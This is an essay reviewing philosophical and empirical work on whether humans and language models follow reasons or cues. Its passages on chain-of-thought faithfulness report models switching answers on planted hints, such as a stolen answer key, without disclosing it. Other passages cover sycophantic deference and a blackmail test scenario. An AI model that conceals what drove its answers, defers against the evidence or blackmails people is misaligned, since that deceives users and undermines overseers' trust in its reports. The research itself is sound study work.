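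On this view, weighing costs and benefits is appropriate behaviour for certain people. An economist who violates the axioms of expected utility can expect a journal to reject her paper, and a manager who can't produce a cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble. Leibo and colleagues contrast them with expert bow makers among the Hadza, a people of Tanzania. The bows work well enough to provide most of the meat in the Hadza diet, yet researchers found that the makers didn't know about some of the trade-offs in bow design and often justified their choices by saying that this was the Hadza way. This is good evidence that people can do something very well without knowing the reasons for their method. It is weaker evidence that the reasons themselves depend on culture, since a bow that is too stiff to draw is a bad bow anywhere.

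*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) extends the claim to facts. It argues that epistemic norms govern which propositions people call facts, and that these norms are as culturally contingent as any others. On this view, the belief that ideally informed and rational people would eventually agree is an optional axiom, like Euclid's axiom about parallel lines.

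### A bat and a ball

Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05, although the answer that comes to mind for the ball is 10 cents. If the ball costs b dollars, the bat costs b + 1.00, so 2b + 1.00 = 1.10 and b = 0.05.

Many psychologists explain the mistake by saying that people have a fast, intuitive system and a slow, deliberate one. Leibo and colleagues explain it with a single network. Its quickest likely continuation is "10 cents", perhaps because of an implicit norm for simple subtraction problems. A longer continuation begins with a decision to go step by step, sets out the two equations and ends with "5 cents". If both answers are in the workspace, the network may favour whichever has a justification attached. Some people sense that something is wrong even as they answer "10 cents". According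 to the theory, this happens because the network gives a fairly high probability to two incompatible continuations.

This explains how someone could arrive at either answer, but not why 5 cents is correct. Either answer can be a likely continuation in the right circumstances, and Leibo and colleagues accept that thinking for longer sometimes makes answers worse. They could say that 5 cents is correct by the norms of arithmetic, which nearly every community enforces. But if a customer with $1.10 pays 10 cents for the ball, she has a dollar left for a bat that now costs $1.10. She is 10 cents short even if everyone in town approves of her arithmetic.

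### The gun-control table

In an experiment by the psychologist Dan Kahan and his colleagues, participants read a table of results from a fictional study. For some the table was about a skin cream, and for others it was about whether banning guns reduces crime. The researchers designed it so that a quick look suggested the wrong conclusion. With made-up figures, it might look like this:

| | Crime fell | Crime rose | Share of cities where crime fell |
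|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Cities without a ban | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Crime fell in more cities with a ban than without one, but only because more cities have a ban. It fell in a larger proportion of the cities without one.

Leibo and colleagues describe how a participant who strongly supports gun control might think about such a table. She is pleased to see the larger number of cities with a ban where crime fell. She remembers that she ought to compare proportions, but when she does, she dislikes the answer and suspects that she has made a mistake. Then it occurs to her that the cities without a ban were probably different to begin with, so she dismisses the proportions, goes back to the raw numbers, and concludes that the ban worked. According to the theory, an implicit norm connected with her political identity guides her reasoning throughout and overrides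 the explicit norm about proportions. This would also explain why people who are good with numbers can do worse on politically charged tables, because they are better at finding sophisticated excuses.

Her point that the cities differed to begin with is sensible. It is undercutting evidence, since it weakens the link between the proportions and the effect of the ban. But it weakens the link between the raw numbers and that effect at least as much, and she uses it only against the figures she dislikes. If she would have raised it whichever way the proportions had come out, it would have been a real reason for her to distrust them. One could test this in a simulation by swapping the figures and checking whether the network still produced the objection. So the mechanism can represent the difference between a reason and an excuse, even though a group might accept either as a justification.

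### What becomes of Carol and Ben

If the theory is right, Carol and Ben differ less than they seemed to. Carol has learned that news of a test cancels an alarm, and Ben has learned to do what the people around him do. Both are completing a pattern, and we call Carol's response the rational one because our community accepts "it's only a test" as a justification. A chatbot that gives the same advice for the same stated reason has met the same standard. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) says that whether an AI's objection is reasonable depends on whether a community treats such objections as valid moves in an argument. It does not require us to find out whether the AI truly comprehends the principles it cites. Brandom also starts from social practice, but he allows that a whole community can be mistaken about what its claims commit it to. Leibo and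 colleagues define norms by the sanctions people actually impose, which makes this kind of mistake harder to describe.

The 2024 paper still separates the thoughts that come before an action, which help to cause it, from the justification a person gives later. The test could have been among the causes of Carol's staying if she had it in mind when she decided to stay, but not if she first thought of it when somebody asked her. We can therefore still ask which considerations moved her. Unlike the other views, the theory holds that those considerations support staying only by the standards of some group.

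### Being right when everybody disagrees

In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna, had his colleagues wash their hands in a solution of chlorinated lime before they examined women in labour. Deaths from childbed fever fell sharply, but many doctors rejected his explanation.

The theory can explain how someone comes to disagree with their profession. No two people have the same memories, and through a long chain of thought a person may apply a familiar standard to something that nobody else has applied it to. Semmelweis's colleagues, for example, already accepted numbers of deaths as evidence. As Leibo and colleagues point out, people can criticise one set of norms by appealing to another set, or even to the same set, so a reformer need not stand outside their culture.

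They have a harder time explaining what Semmelweis was right *about*. Drawing on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, they describe a scientific revolution as a social struggle, which the new side wins by such means as establishing its own journals and reviewers. Scientific communities may well change their minds this way, but handwashing was saving women's lives before Semmelweis had won any such struggle.

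Their general approach comes from the American philosopher Richard Rorty. According to Knowles (2026), Rorty thought that language has causal relations to the world but doesn't represent it, and that we should aim to cope with reality rather than copy it. He regarded "true" mainly as a compliment we give to statements we agree with, though we can also use the word to caution that future audiences may persuade us to change our minds.

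The cautionary use of "true" fits Semmelweis quite well. A colleague could have said, "We all agree that washing is pointless, but perhaps it isn't true." Yet future audiences can also be worse informed. If doctors a century later had lost the records and stopped washing their hands, they would have changed their minds without correcting anything. Rorty later moved some way towards his critics. Voparil (2026) describes how, after an exchange with the philosopher Bjørn Ramberg, Rorty came to accept relations between words and the world, and talk of getting things right. A pragmatist who follows the later Rorty can say that Semmelweis got something right while his colleagues got it wrong, but then being right is more than having the approval of one's community.

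### Disapproval and invalidity

Logicians call an inference invalid if its premises could be true and its conclusion false. Suppose someone reasons that if it rained, the streets are wet; the streets are wet; so it rained. This inference is invalid because both premises could be true on a dry night if a water main had burst. It would still be invalid if a community accepted it and taught it in schools.

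People also punish one another for good reasoning. Suppose an accountant works out from the books that her firm is insolvent, and the firm dismisses her for saying so. Leibo and colleagues can reply that the firm punished her for disloyalty, and that the norms of accountancy still approve of how she reached her conclusion. This reply is fair, since several norms can apply to one remark, but it requires a way to tell disapproval of her reasoning from disapproval of her. The obvious way is to look at what the critic says, because "that doesn't follow" is about whether the premises support the conclusion. If it meant only that the group disapproves of the step, the only answer to "why not?" would be that people disapprove. Logicians can give a better answer by describing a counterexample, such as the burst water main.

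In 2024, Leibo and colleagues anticipated something like this. They wrote that a logical argument is a kind of persuasive argument that works on listeners trained in the relevant kind of logic. They also pointed to experiments in which people often fail to use *modus tollens* (if p then q; not q; so not p) on unfamiliar laboratory puzzles but follow it easily in an argument. These findings show that people's skill at logic depends on context, but not that validity does. The experimenters had to know which answers were valid to count the failures.

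### Repetition and sound arguments

According to Leibo and colleagues, an implicit norm is no more likely to shift towards a sound argument than towards a bad one. Repeatedly hearing or doing something changes the norm, but thinking about it does not. They compare this with language models, in which adjusting the weights changes behaviour more robustly than writing instructions in the prompt. The claim is rather bleak, since they also think that implicit norms guide most social behaviour. On this view, someone who hears a fallacy every day will come to find it natural, and seeing once what is wrong with it won't remove the habit.

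Whether people come to reason better would then depend on what they repeat. The 2024 paper describes how good arguments could gain an advantage. A person invents a justification after the fact, others find it convincing and pass it on, and eventually people have heard it so often that it shapes what they do. Groups can also recognise better proposals than their members came up with alone, if the members share epistemic norms and none has too much power over the others. Consolidation would still happen regardless of an argument's quality, but it would work on arguments that people had already sorted. If people sorted them only by how much they liked them, sound arguments would have no advantage.

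The statement about implicit norms makes sense only if an argument can be sound without being locally popular. If a sound argument were just one that the community accepted, people would presumably repeat it more often than an argument they rejected, and implicit norms *would* tend to move towards it. Leibo and colleagues could reply that they are applying the standards of their own scientific community, but this would not help them describe a case in which that community has been repeating a bad argument.

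### Can the theory recommend itself?

Leibo and colleagues argue for their theory roughly as follows:

1. Pattern completion can explain everything that theories of reward or utility explain.
2. It does so with fewer assumptions, because nobody has to specify in advance what people want.
3. When two theories explain the same data, we should prefer the simpler one.
4. So we should prefer pattern completion.

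By their own account, the third step is an epistemic norm that some communities enforce and others might not. Suppose an economist's profession rejects any paper that departs from expected utility. If she ignores the argument because it breaks her profession's rules, she is rational in their sense. They can't object that she has overlooked a better-supported theory, unless "better supported" just means supported by another group's standards.

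In a footnote to the 2024 paper, Leibo and his colleagues deny that their model describes how humans "really are" and say that a theory can be judged only by its usefulness. In a forum discussion about whether the theory could capture the effect of fetal alcohol syndrome on emotional regulation, Leibo replied that all theories are wrong in some ways and that this one was a useful improvement on the theory of the rational actor. In the paper on personhood, he and his colleagues distinguish pragmatism from relativism. Relativists, they say, believe in moral truths that hold relative to a culture, whereas pragmatists stop looking for something that would make norms true and compare them in other ways, for instance by their consequences. They also deny that "anything goes" and accept that better information could resolve some disagreements.

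This makes the position consistent, but perhaps weakens it too much as an argument. Tartaglia argues that Rorty relied on a "social standpoint strategy" to make his views fit together, and that to the extent the strategy succeeds, it removes almost all the argumentative force of his pragmatism. Something similar happens here, because the economist can answer that her own theory is more useful for what she wants to do. Rorty's defence, as Huetter (2023) reports it, is that realists are no better off, because they have no non-circular way to justify the criteria by which they test their descriptions of the world. That is a good reply to anyone who claims to have proved her standards without assuming any. It doesn't follow that all standards are equally good, and Leibo and colleagues don't say that it does.

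Their first step is questionable even on pragmatic grounds. They support it by noting that a sufficiently powerful network, told that the goal of a game is to maximise some quantity, will choose the moves that maximise it. But a network that can imitate the agents of any rival theory is compatible with whatever people do. To predict what they will do, we have to know what is in the network, and most of that is left open. The theory does yield some conjectures, such as that populations will tend to keep their established norms and that newcomers will adopt them, but theories that treat norms as stable equilibria among reward-seekers also predict that norms will persist.

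### Letting the world decide

The best answer available to Leibo and colleagues is that some communities choose to settle questions by testing their beliefs against the non-human world, and they don't choose the results. Scientists, for example, expect one another to run the experiment and accept the result. Leibo and colleagues also describe communities of forecasters, who practise techniques such as expressing their beliefs as probabilities and revising them when new data come in. Forecasters admire good technique for its own sake, but they can also check whether it makes their predictions more accurate.

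In *Pragmatic Reflections on Rorty's "Pragmatism"*, a reply to Rorty, Leiter (2007) notes that what counts as empirical success still depends on norms such as replicability and controlling for extraneous factors. These norms determine what makes a test fair, but they don't determine its result.

Testing claims against the world is hard to reconcile with Rorty's view. As Knowles explains, he wanted people to free themselves from all non-human standards for what they are entitled to say. Leibo and colleagues could answer that experiments have authority over scientists only because scientists have agreed to give it to them. Agreement may be the source of that authority, but bacteria killed the Vienna doctors' patients regardless of what the doctors had agreed.

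The difference between Carol and Ben also appears among forecasters. Suppose one forecaster copies the consensus about an election to avoid the embarrassment of standing out. Another studies the polls and gives the consensus only as much weight as its past accuracy justifies. For months they publish the same number. Then both learn that the consensus came from a faulty spreadsheet, which everybody else is still using. The second forecaster changes her number, while the first keeps his because changing it would still make him stand out. Pragmatists follow William James in asking whether a distinction makes a practical difference. This one affects what the forecasters publish and how often they are right.

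## Evidence on whether language models follow considerations or cues

To test whether a language model follows considerations or cues, researchers change one feature of a prompt that has no bearing on the right answer, keep everything else the same, and run the model again. If the model's answers change, it was following that feature.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a program that finds such cases in ordinary conversations. In one, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by its first input, rounds down and adds its second input, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. But the programmer had named the inputs "max" and "min", and Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", which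 doesn't change what the function does, Gemma misstated the range in only 1 of 30.

Names like "max" and "min" are normally evidence of what a function does. But here Gemma's input included the arithmetic, which determines what the function does whatever the names suggest. Karvonen and colleagues were looking for odd behaviour, so we can't infer from this example how often models make this kind of mistake.

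### Planted hints

Other researchers plant a cue and check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions it. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples whose correct answer was always the same letter, or told them that an authority favoured a particular answer. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), these features systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

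Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions on academic subjects. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, another model judged whether the chain of thought openly relied on the hint. The chain of thought did so in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate varied little with model size but a lot with the kind of hint.

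| Hint | Does it support the answer? | Switches to the hinted answer | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | Weakly | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | Yes, if the professor knows the subject | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list it as correct | Yes | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | It supports giving the answer, not believing it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
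| It comes from a stolen answer key | Yes, though using it is cheating | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Most of these hints offer a reason as well as a cue, just as a student who learns that an expert favours B has some reason to favour B. Young's remaining hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, which gave no support for choosing it. That hint produced 186 switches in about 6,000 attempts, compared with 3,232 for the stolen key. So the models mostly switched answers when the prompt gave them something that looked like evidence.

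When a model switches its answer because of the professor and then justifies the new answer with a paragraph of chemistry, the considerations it cites may have had little to do with the switch. Some of the silent switches could be chance, because models sometimes change an answer when nothing relevant has changed. If the reordered lists are a guide, chance could account for up to 186 of the 650 switches in the first row, which would leave at least 464 unexplained.

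The rates also depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. A method that began with a keyword search gave a rate of 97.3% for the professor, because models often mentioned him without openly relying on him. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double Chen's, probably in part because Young worded the hints more explicitly. In another keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought contained an acknowledgement, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suspects that models suppress the admission, though they may just have learned that a final answer should discuss the subject. Either way, a user who reads only the final answer is misinformed.

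Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave something out without being false. They had small models answer the same question many times and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 answers would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4B, this chance was close to 0.9 when the hint was a professor's opinion. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its answers would reach 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89, and most users see only one answer. When the hint was in attached data or in black squares marking an option, generating more answers hardly raised the chance of a mention.

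Their other experiments are more persuasive. They replaced chains of thought that never mentioned the hint with three dots. In many settings this changed more than a fifth of the answers, so the written argument had some effect on the answer. The hint may have led the model to construct an argument, which then helped to produce the answer. The gun-control supporter who persuaded herself to disregard the proportions did something similar.

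### Corrupting the working

Inserting a false step is another way to test whether the written steps matter. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had solved correctly, changed one step in its solution, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B followed the false step to a wrong answer, rather than ignoring or correcting it, in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on academic multiple-choice questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning puzzles. The kind of error mattered much less than the difficulty of the problem. With numerical errors alone, the rate was 16 times higher on multistep arithmetic from the hard set than on the school problems.

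Jia and Mu conclude that a chain of thought is decorative on easy problems and affects the answer on hard ones. A model that ignores a false step on an easy problem may be like a person who can do a sum in her head and rightly ignores a wrong figure in her notes. Following a false step on a hard problem is a mistake, but one we would expect from a thinker who uses the step as a premise. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that models draw conclusions from what they have written when they can't reach the answer without it.

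When a language model writes a sound argument and then a correct answer, we can't infer that the argument led to the answer. Millière and Buckner describe research in which models trained on invalid or even nonsensical chains of thought sometimes gave more correct answers than models trained on valid ones. Writing any text gives a network more steps of computation before it answers, and it may use them for something the words don't describe. Valid steps may still affect the answers of a model that was trained on valid ones.

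*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted reasons rather than errors into a model's working. The inserted text was an instruction to leave Einstein out of the answer, and the reason given was either that the model hated humans or that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. As the title indicates, the inserted reasoning affected the answers and the models did not disclose this.

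### When the user disagrees

People usually call a chatbot *sycophantic*, meaning too deferential to the user, if it gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees. But an opinion can be evidence, as it was when Ben saw his colleagues leaving. To measure sycophancy, researchers have to distinguish excessive deference from reasonable trust in what somebody says.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, did this by changing who held the opinion. They asked six models for the probability of some outcome, such as how a negotiation would end. In one version of the prompt nobody gave an opinion, in another a named third party predicted the outcome, and in another the user did. Any extra movement towards the user, beyond what the third party produced, counts as sycophancy:

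ln[p(user) / (1 − p(user))] − ln[p(third party) / (1 − p(third party))]

This came to 0.069 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which would move a probability of 50% to about 52%. For Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, it was 0.624, enough to move 50% to 65%. The user's opinion moved GPT-4o mini by 0.398 compared with no opinion, but a third party's opinion had most of the same effect (0.323). The user's opinion moved Llama 3.2 3B somewhat more (0.551), and a third party's opinion would have produced none of that movement. A test that only counted changed answers would have made these two models look alike.

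The same researchers also checked the models against their own probabilities. Suppose a model puts an outcome at 50%, and says that a certain piece of evidence has an 80% chance of turning up if the outcome is coming and a 40% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the evidence should raise its estimate to

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 67%.

If the model's estimate is 80%, it has overreacted, and a user's agreement will tend to increase the error. If its estimate is 55%, the user's agreement may move it closer to 67%, though for a bad reason. Atwell and colleagues found both patterns in most of the models. Their standard is too strict for some conversations because it doesn't count the user's opinion as evidence. For example, a nurse who disagrees with a chatbot about her own patient probably has information the chatbot lacks.

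Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested the newer models GPT-5.6 (two versions), Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models accepted the claim more often from a user than from a neutral third party, and far more often from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool than from either. They also accepted a source's claim more often when its stated record of accuracy was better. When the user and a trusted source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

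The researchers tested for something like Ben's awkwardness at sitting alone by telling the models either that the user would see the answer and could reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases, which counts against the idea that the models were trying to please somebody in the conversation. Raters' approval during training may still have created the habit, since Maya's honesty also outlasted the praise that taught it.

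Resisting the user is not always a sign of good judgement either. Across cases where the new claim was right and cases where it was wrong, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When a credible source made the same claim, Opus 5 accepted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98% of the time. Opus 5 was harder to mislead, but it was hardly more likely to accept a claim from a credible source than from a user.

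Shapira and colleagues also looked for the mechanism of deference in two small models. For each weight w, they estimated how much less likely a deferential answer would become if they set w to zero, using −w × ∂ℓ/∂w, where ℓ is a number that rises as the answer becomes less likely. They then removed the 1,000 weights with the highest estimates, out of billions, sparing those that mattered for ordinary questions. The models deferred less to users, even with new questions and new wording, and kept their other abilities, but they became worse at accepting correct information from experts and tools. When the researchers chose weights again using only examples of reliable sources, about a third were the same. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so deferring to users and accepting information from reliable sources seem to share only part of their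 mechanism.

A model's chain of thought can sometimes show whether it is following considerations or cues. *Talked Out of the Truth*, a 2026 study of models that interpret images, counts a model as sycophantic if it reaches the right answer and then switches to the user's without citing new visual evidence. The model may still treat the user's belief as a hypothesis and check it against the picture. Admitting to deference doesn't correct it, however. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a model that learned to argue for "yes", write that it was deferring to the user, and answer "no". Its explanation had become more faithful, but it still had no better reason for its answer.

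### Logic and content

The argument "All roses are flowers; some flowers fade quickly; so some roses fade quickly" is invalid, because the flowers that fade quickly might all be poppies. People accept invalid arguments more readily when they find the conclusion believable, which psychologists call a *content effect*. Millière and Buckner report that Lampinen and colleagues found the same effect in language models. The models did better when the valid answer was also the believable one, and they tended to be less confident on problems that took people longer.

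This behaviour has at least two possible explanations. A model may have no grasp of logical form and prefer familiar conclusions, or it may have a general procedure for logic that something else interferes with. According to Millière and Buckner, Kim and colleagues (2025) found evidence of a circuit (a part of the network that carries out a particular computation) that handles syllogisms the same way whatever they are about. But knowledge of the world stored in other parts of the model can override the circuit when it conflicts with the logical conclusion. If so, a model could have the procedure and still give the wrong answer about roses. It could also answer correctly when the conclusion is believable without having used the procedure.

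Wu and colleagues (2025) tracked how such a procedure develops. They trained a network on simple programs containing lines such as "a = 7", "b = a" and "c = b", and asked it for the value of a variable. To find the value of c, it had to trace c back to b, b to a, and a to 7. The network first used shortcuts tied to particular content, and later learned to pass information step by step along the chain, whatever the names and values were. The researchers confirmed this by altering its internal states and observing how the answers changed. Nobody had written the procedure into the network, so training on examples can produce something more general than a store of examples. But this network learned from a small formal language, in which the shortcuts eventually stop working. In ordinary text, a shortcut such as accepting believable conclusions works more often, because believable conclusions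 are usually true.

### Finding what matters morally

A chatbot can often give the conventional verdict on a moral dilemma and defend it well. In *Nature* in February 2026, Haas, Joshua May and colleagues argued that this does not establish moral competence, which they define as producing appropriate answers *because of* the morally relevant considerations. UAB Reporter (2026), from May's university, describes the tests they propose. Researchers should invent cases unlike any in the training text, since models have probably read the familiar dilemmas along with people's answers. They should also change one detail at a time. If a husband lies to his wife, the verdict should depend on whether he is hiding a surprise party, but not on the day of the week. Finally, they should vary the format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple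 choice or open-ended.

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate models' moral abilities. Nearly all made the task easier by using cases whose descriptions already picked out the relevant facts. Only one required a model to find those facts in a stream of raw information, and only three checked whether a model could tell that it needed to know more.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to measure how much difference this makes. They first gave six models 12 short dilemmas from earlier research. About 590 people compared the models' answers with each other and with answers by members of the public, judging, among other things, which best identified the morally important features. The researchers used these choices to calculate a score β for each model, with the human answers set at 0. A model's chance of beating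 the human answer is e^β / (1 + e^β). GPT-4o scored 0.33, or a 58% chance, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14, or 53%.

They then wrote 12 new cases, leaving out loaded words such as "steal" and adding irrelevant details. GPT-4o no longer did significantly better than the public at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell to −0.35, a 41% chance, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chatbot also did significantly worse than the public. None of the models differed significantly from people at drawing the reasons together into a conclusion. This pattern fits the suspicion that the models had relied on wording that flagged what was important.

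The comparison is not quite fair to the models, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers but took the first answer from each model. Professional philosophers did no better than the public, so the judges may have missed some of what makes a moral analysis good. All six models are now old. The method Haas and her colleagues propose would be more direct, because it checks whether a detail changes the model's verdict rather than whether judges like the model's list of details.

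### Teaching the principle as well as the example

If a model trained on examples learns only which response goes with which situation, teaching it the reasons might help in situations the examples left out. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that demonstrations of good behaviour were often insufficient. Training Claude to explain why some actions were better than others was more effective, as was training it on fuller descriptions of its character. Documents about Claude's principles, and even stories about AIs behaving well, improved its behaviour in tests that looked nothing like this material.

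Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the study, describes a test in which a model could blackmail someone. Training on good responses reduced the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%, and training on the same responses with ethical deliberation included reduced it to 3%. The deliberation may have helped just by adding more text to learn from. But that would not as easily explain why training on conversations in which Claude advised users about their dilemmas improved its own conduct as much as training on a body of text 28 times larger that imitated the test.

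In a related experiment, Anthropic researchers tried to control what a model would learn from a fixed set of examples. One model first read documents that attributed its cheese preferences to valuing affordability, and another read documents that attributed the same preferences to favoring American products. The researchers then trained both on the same examples of which cheeses to prefer. Afterwards, each model applied the value it had read about to its preferences on other matters. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports the researchers' point that demonstrations show a model what to do but not why.

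*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that training on documents about a principle did not reliably lead two models to act on it. The researchers trained both models on documents about a charter of principles, then on demonstrations of all but two of its clauses. The models fully learned the demonstrated clauses but improved only weakly and inconsistently on the other two. Some of that improvement came from demonstrations contained in the documents, because it shrank when the researchers replaced those demonstrations with an equal amount of description.

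Even the successful cases can be interpreted in two ways. The model that prefers affordable cheese may treat a low price as a reason, or the documents may have taught it what a thrifty character is likely to say. To find out, one could tell it that its favourite cheese has tripled in price. If the model prefers the cheese because it is affordable, the preference should disappear, even though every example in its training favoured that cheese. If it keeps recommending the cheese and calling it good value, it has learned the explanation only as something to say.

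### Proofs that nobody had written

Sceptics have often pointed to easy questions that language models got wrong. Millière and Buckner mention models that could solve advanced mathematical problems but failed on variations of the question whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. One explanation was that models succeed only on problems similar to examples they have memorised. In 2026, however, AI systems proved conjectures that had long been open, and the proofs were checked by computer programs. These programs accept a proof only if each line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, so they reject an invalid step however fluently it is written.

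The systems could not have recalled these proofs, since nobody had written them. They had been trained on many other proofs and presumably reused techniques from them, but human mathematicians do that too. They also could not have succeeded by guessing and letting the checker throw out the failures, because a proof with 200 steps and ten plausible options at each has 10²⁰⁰ possible sequences. Checking every step doesn't solve the problem, because a checker only establishes that a step is valid, and countless valid steps lead nowhere. Something in the systems must therefore have been sensitive to what would support the theorem.

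For philosophers who think flexible guidance is enough, that makes a new proof a good example of responding to reasons. It also partly meets Broome's requirement, if the system abandons a line of argument when a check fails. Boghossian would still ask whether the system drew its conclusion because it took the premises to support it. The checker can't settle this, because it examines only the finished proof, not how the system arrived at it. A Kantian could add that a valid proof is no evidence that its author can think of the conclusion as its own. For Brandom, someone must also take responsibility for the theorem when a colleague asks what it means for the rest of the subject.

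Success in mathematics is also weak evidence about subjects where nothing checks each step. Sonnet 5, a model from the same year, often gave up correct answers because a user disagreed. People are uneven in this way too. For example, an excellent mathematician may buy shares because her neighbours did.

Mathematics allows an unusually clean version of the fire alarm test. Researchers can take a theorem that a system has proved, remove an assumption the proof needs, and ask for the proof again. The system should stop at the step that used the assumption if it was following the argument, but will carry on to the end if it was following how the problem looked.

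## Evidence on whether language models know why they conclude what they do

In late 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its writing process. According to the description, it had read the poem aloud several times and adjusted the rhythm until it felt right, but Gemini had no way of reading anything aloud. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, think it was most likely imitating what people write about their own creative work.

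A model could explain why it reached a conclusion without knowing the real reason, and its explanation might still be true by luck. To find out whether a model knows its own reasons, researchers have to rule out every other way it could have produced a correct explanation.

### What an experiment would have to show

A model can describe itself correctly because its training text described models like it, or because it has read its own output and drawn an inference, as anybody else could. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four requirements to exclude these cases:

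- *Accuracy.* The model's description of its internal state is true.
- *Grounding.* The description depends on the state, so a different state would have produced a different description.
- *Internality.* The state affects the description by a route inside the network, and not through words the model has already written.
- *Metacognitive representation.* The model registers that it is in the state before it describes it.

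Lindsey illustrates the last requirement with a model that researchers stimulate so that it tends to say "love". If they ask what it is thinking about, it may begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because of this tendency. Its answer is true, but nothing in the model registered what it was thinking about until it said the final word. Lindsey says his own experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet this requirement.

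Comșa and Shanahan set a much weaker standard. They count a model's report about its own state as introspective if the report is accurate and the state helped to cause it, even if the model inferred the state from its own output. Their example is *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Gemini could sometimes judge from the style of its own text whether the temperature was low or high, and they accept this as a minimal case of introspection.

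Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with the example of a sleeping man. An experimenter takes his temperature, wakes him and shows him the thermometer. He can now say correctly whether he has a fever, but he hasn't introspected. Song and colleagues therefore require *privileged access* for introspection, meaning that the model must learn about its state by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

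They then tested four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families. The models nearly always judged their temperature to be high when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and low when it asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting was. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than another model's. These results are a good reason to reject the looser definition, but they are little evidence about whether models know why they conclude what they do. Temperature takes effect only after the network has calculated its probabilities, so the network could infer the setting only from the words chosen.

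Cues in the input can also make a model appear to know its own internal states when it doesn't. Ji-An and colleagues computed labels from models' internal activity and had the models predict them, which they did well. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, showed that simple classifiers given only the input words did as well or better. When they changed the labels so that the meaning of the text no longer predicted them, a model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

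### Predicting their own behaviour

If a model has knowledge of itself that outsiders lack, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model that has studied it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict a property of their own answers or another model's, such as the answer's third letter. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, after training on Llama's behaviour, was correct 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o. When further training changed how a model behaved, its predictions about itself changed accordingly.

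A commenter in the forum discussion *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* suspects that the trained models ignore the part of the question about themselves. A model asked for the third letter of the answer it would give may just work out the answer and look at its third letter. Binder and colleagues also think that models probably simulate themselves in a similar way. This would explain why a model has an advantage over outsiders, who can't run its network, in predicting its own answers, but it would tell the model only *what* it would conclude, not why. The models had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, which would require knowing something about what influences their answers.

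A model's advantage over other models in predicting itself can also come from resemblance, since models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones and each model is most similar to itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controlled for this when comparing models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities they gave to strings of words. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which summarises the results for 21 models, similarity between models accounted for the match, with no sign of privileged access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, mentions contrary evidence that systems for translating a model's internal activity into words usually work better when researchers build them from that same model. The survey concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable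 conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

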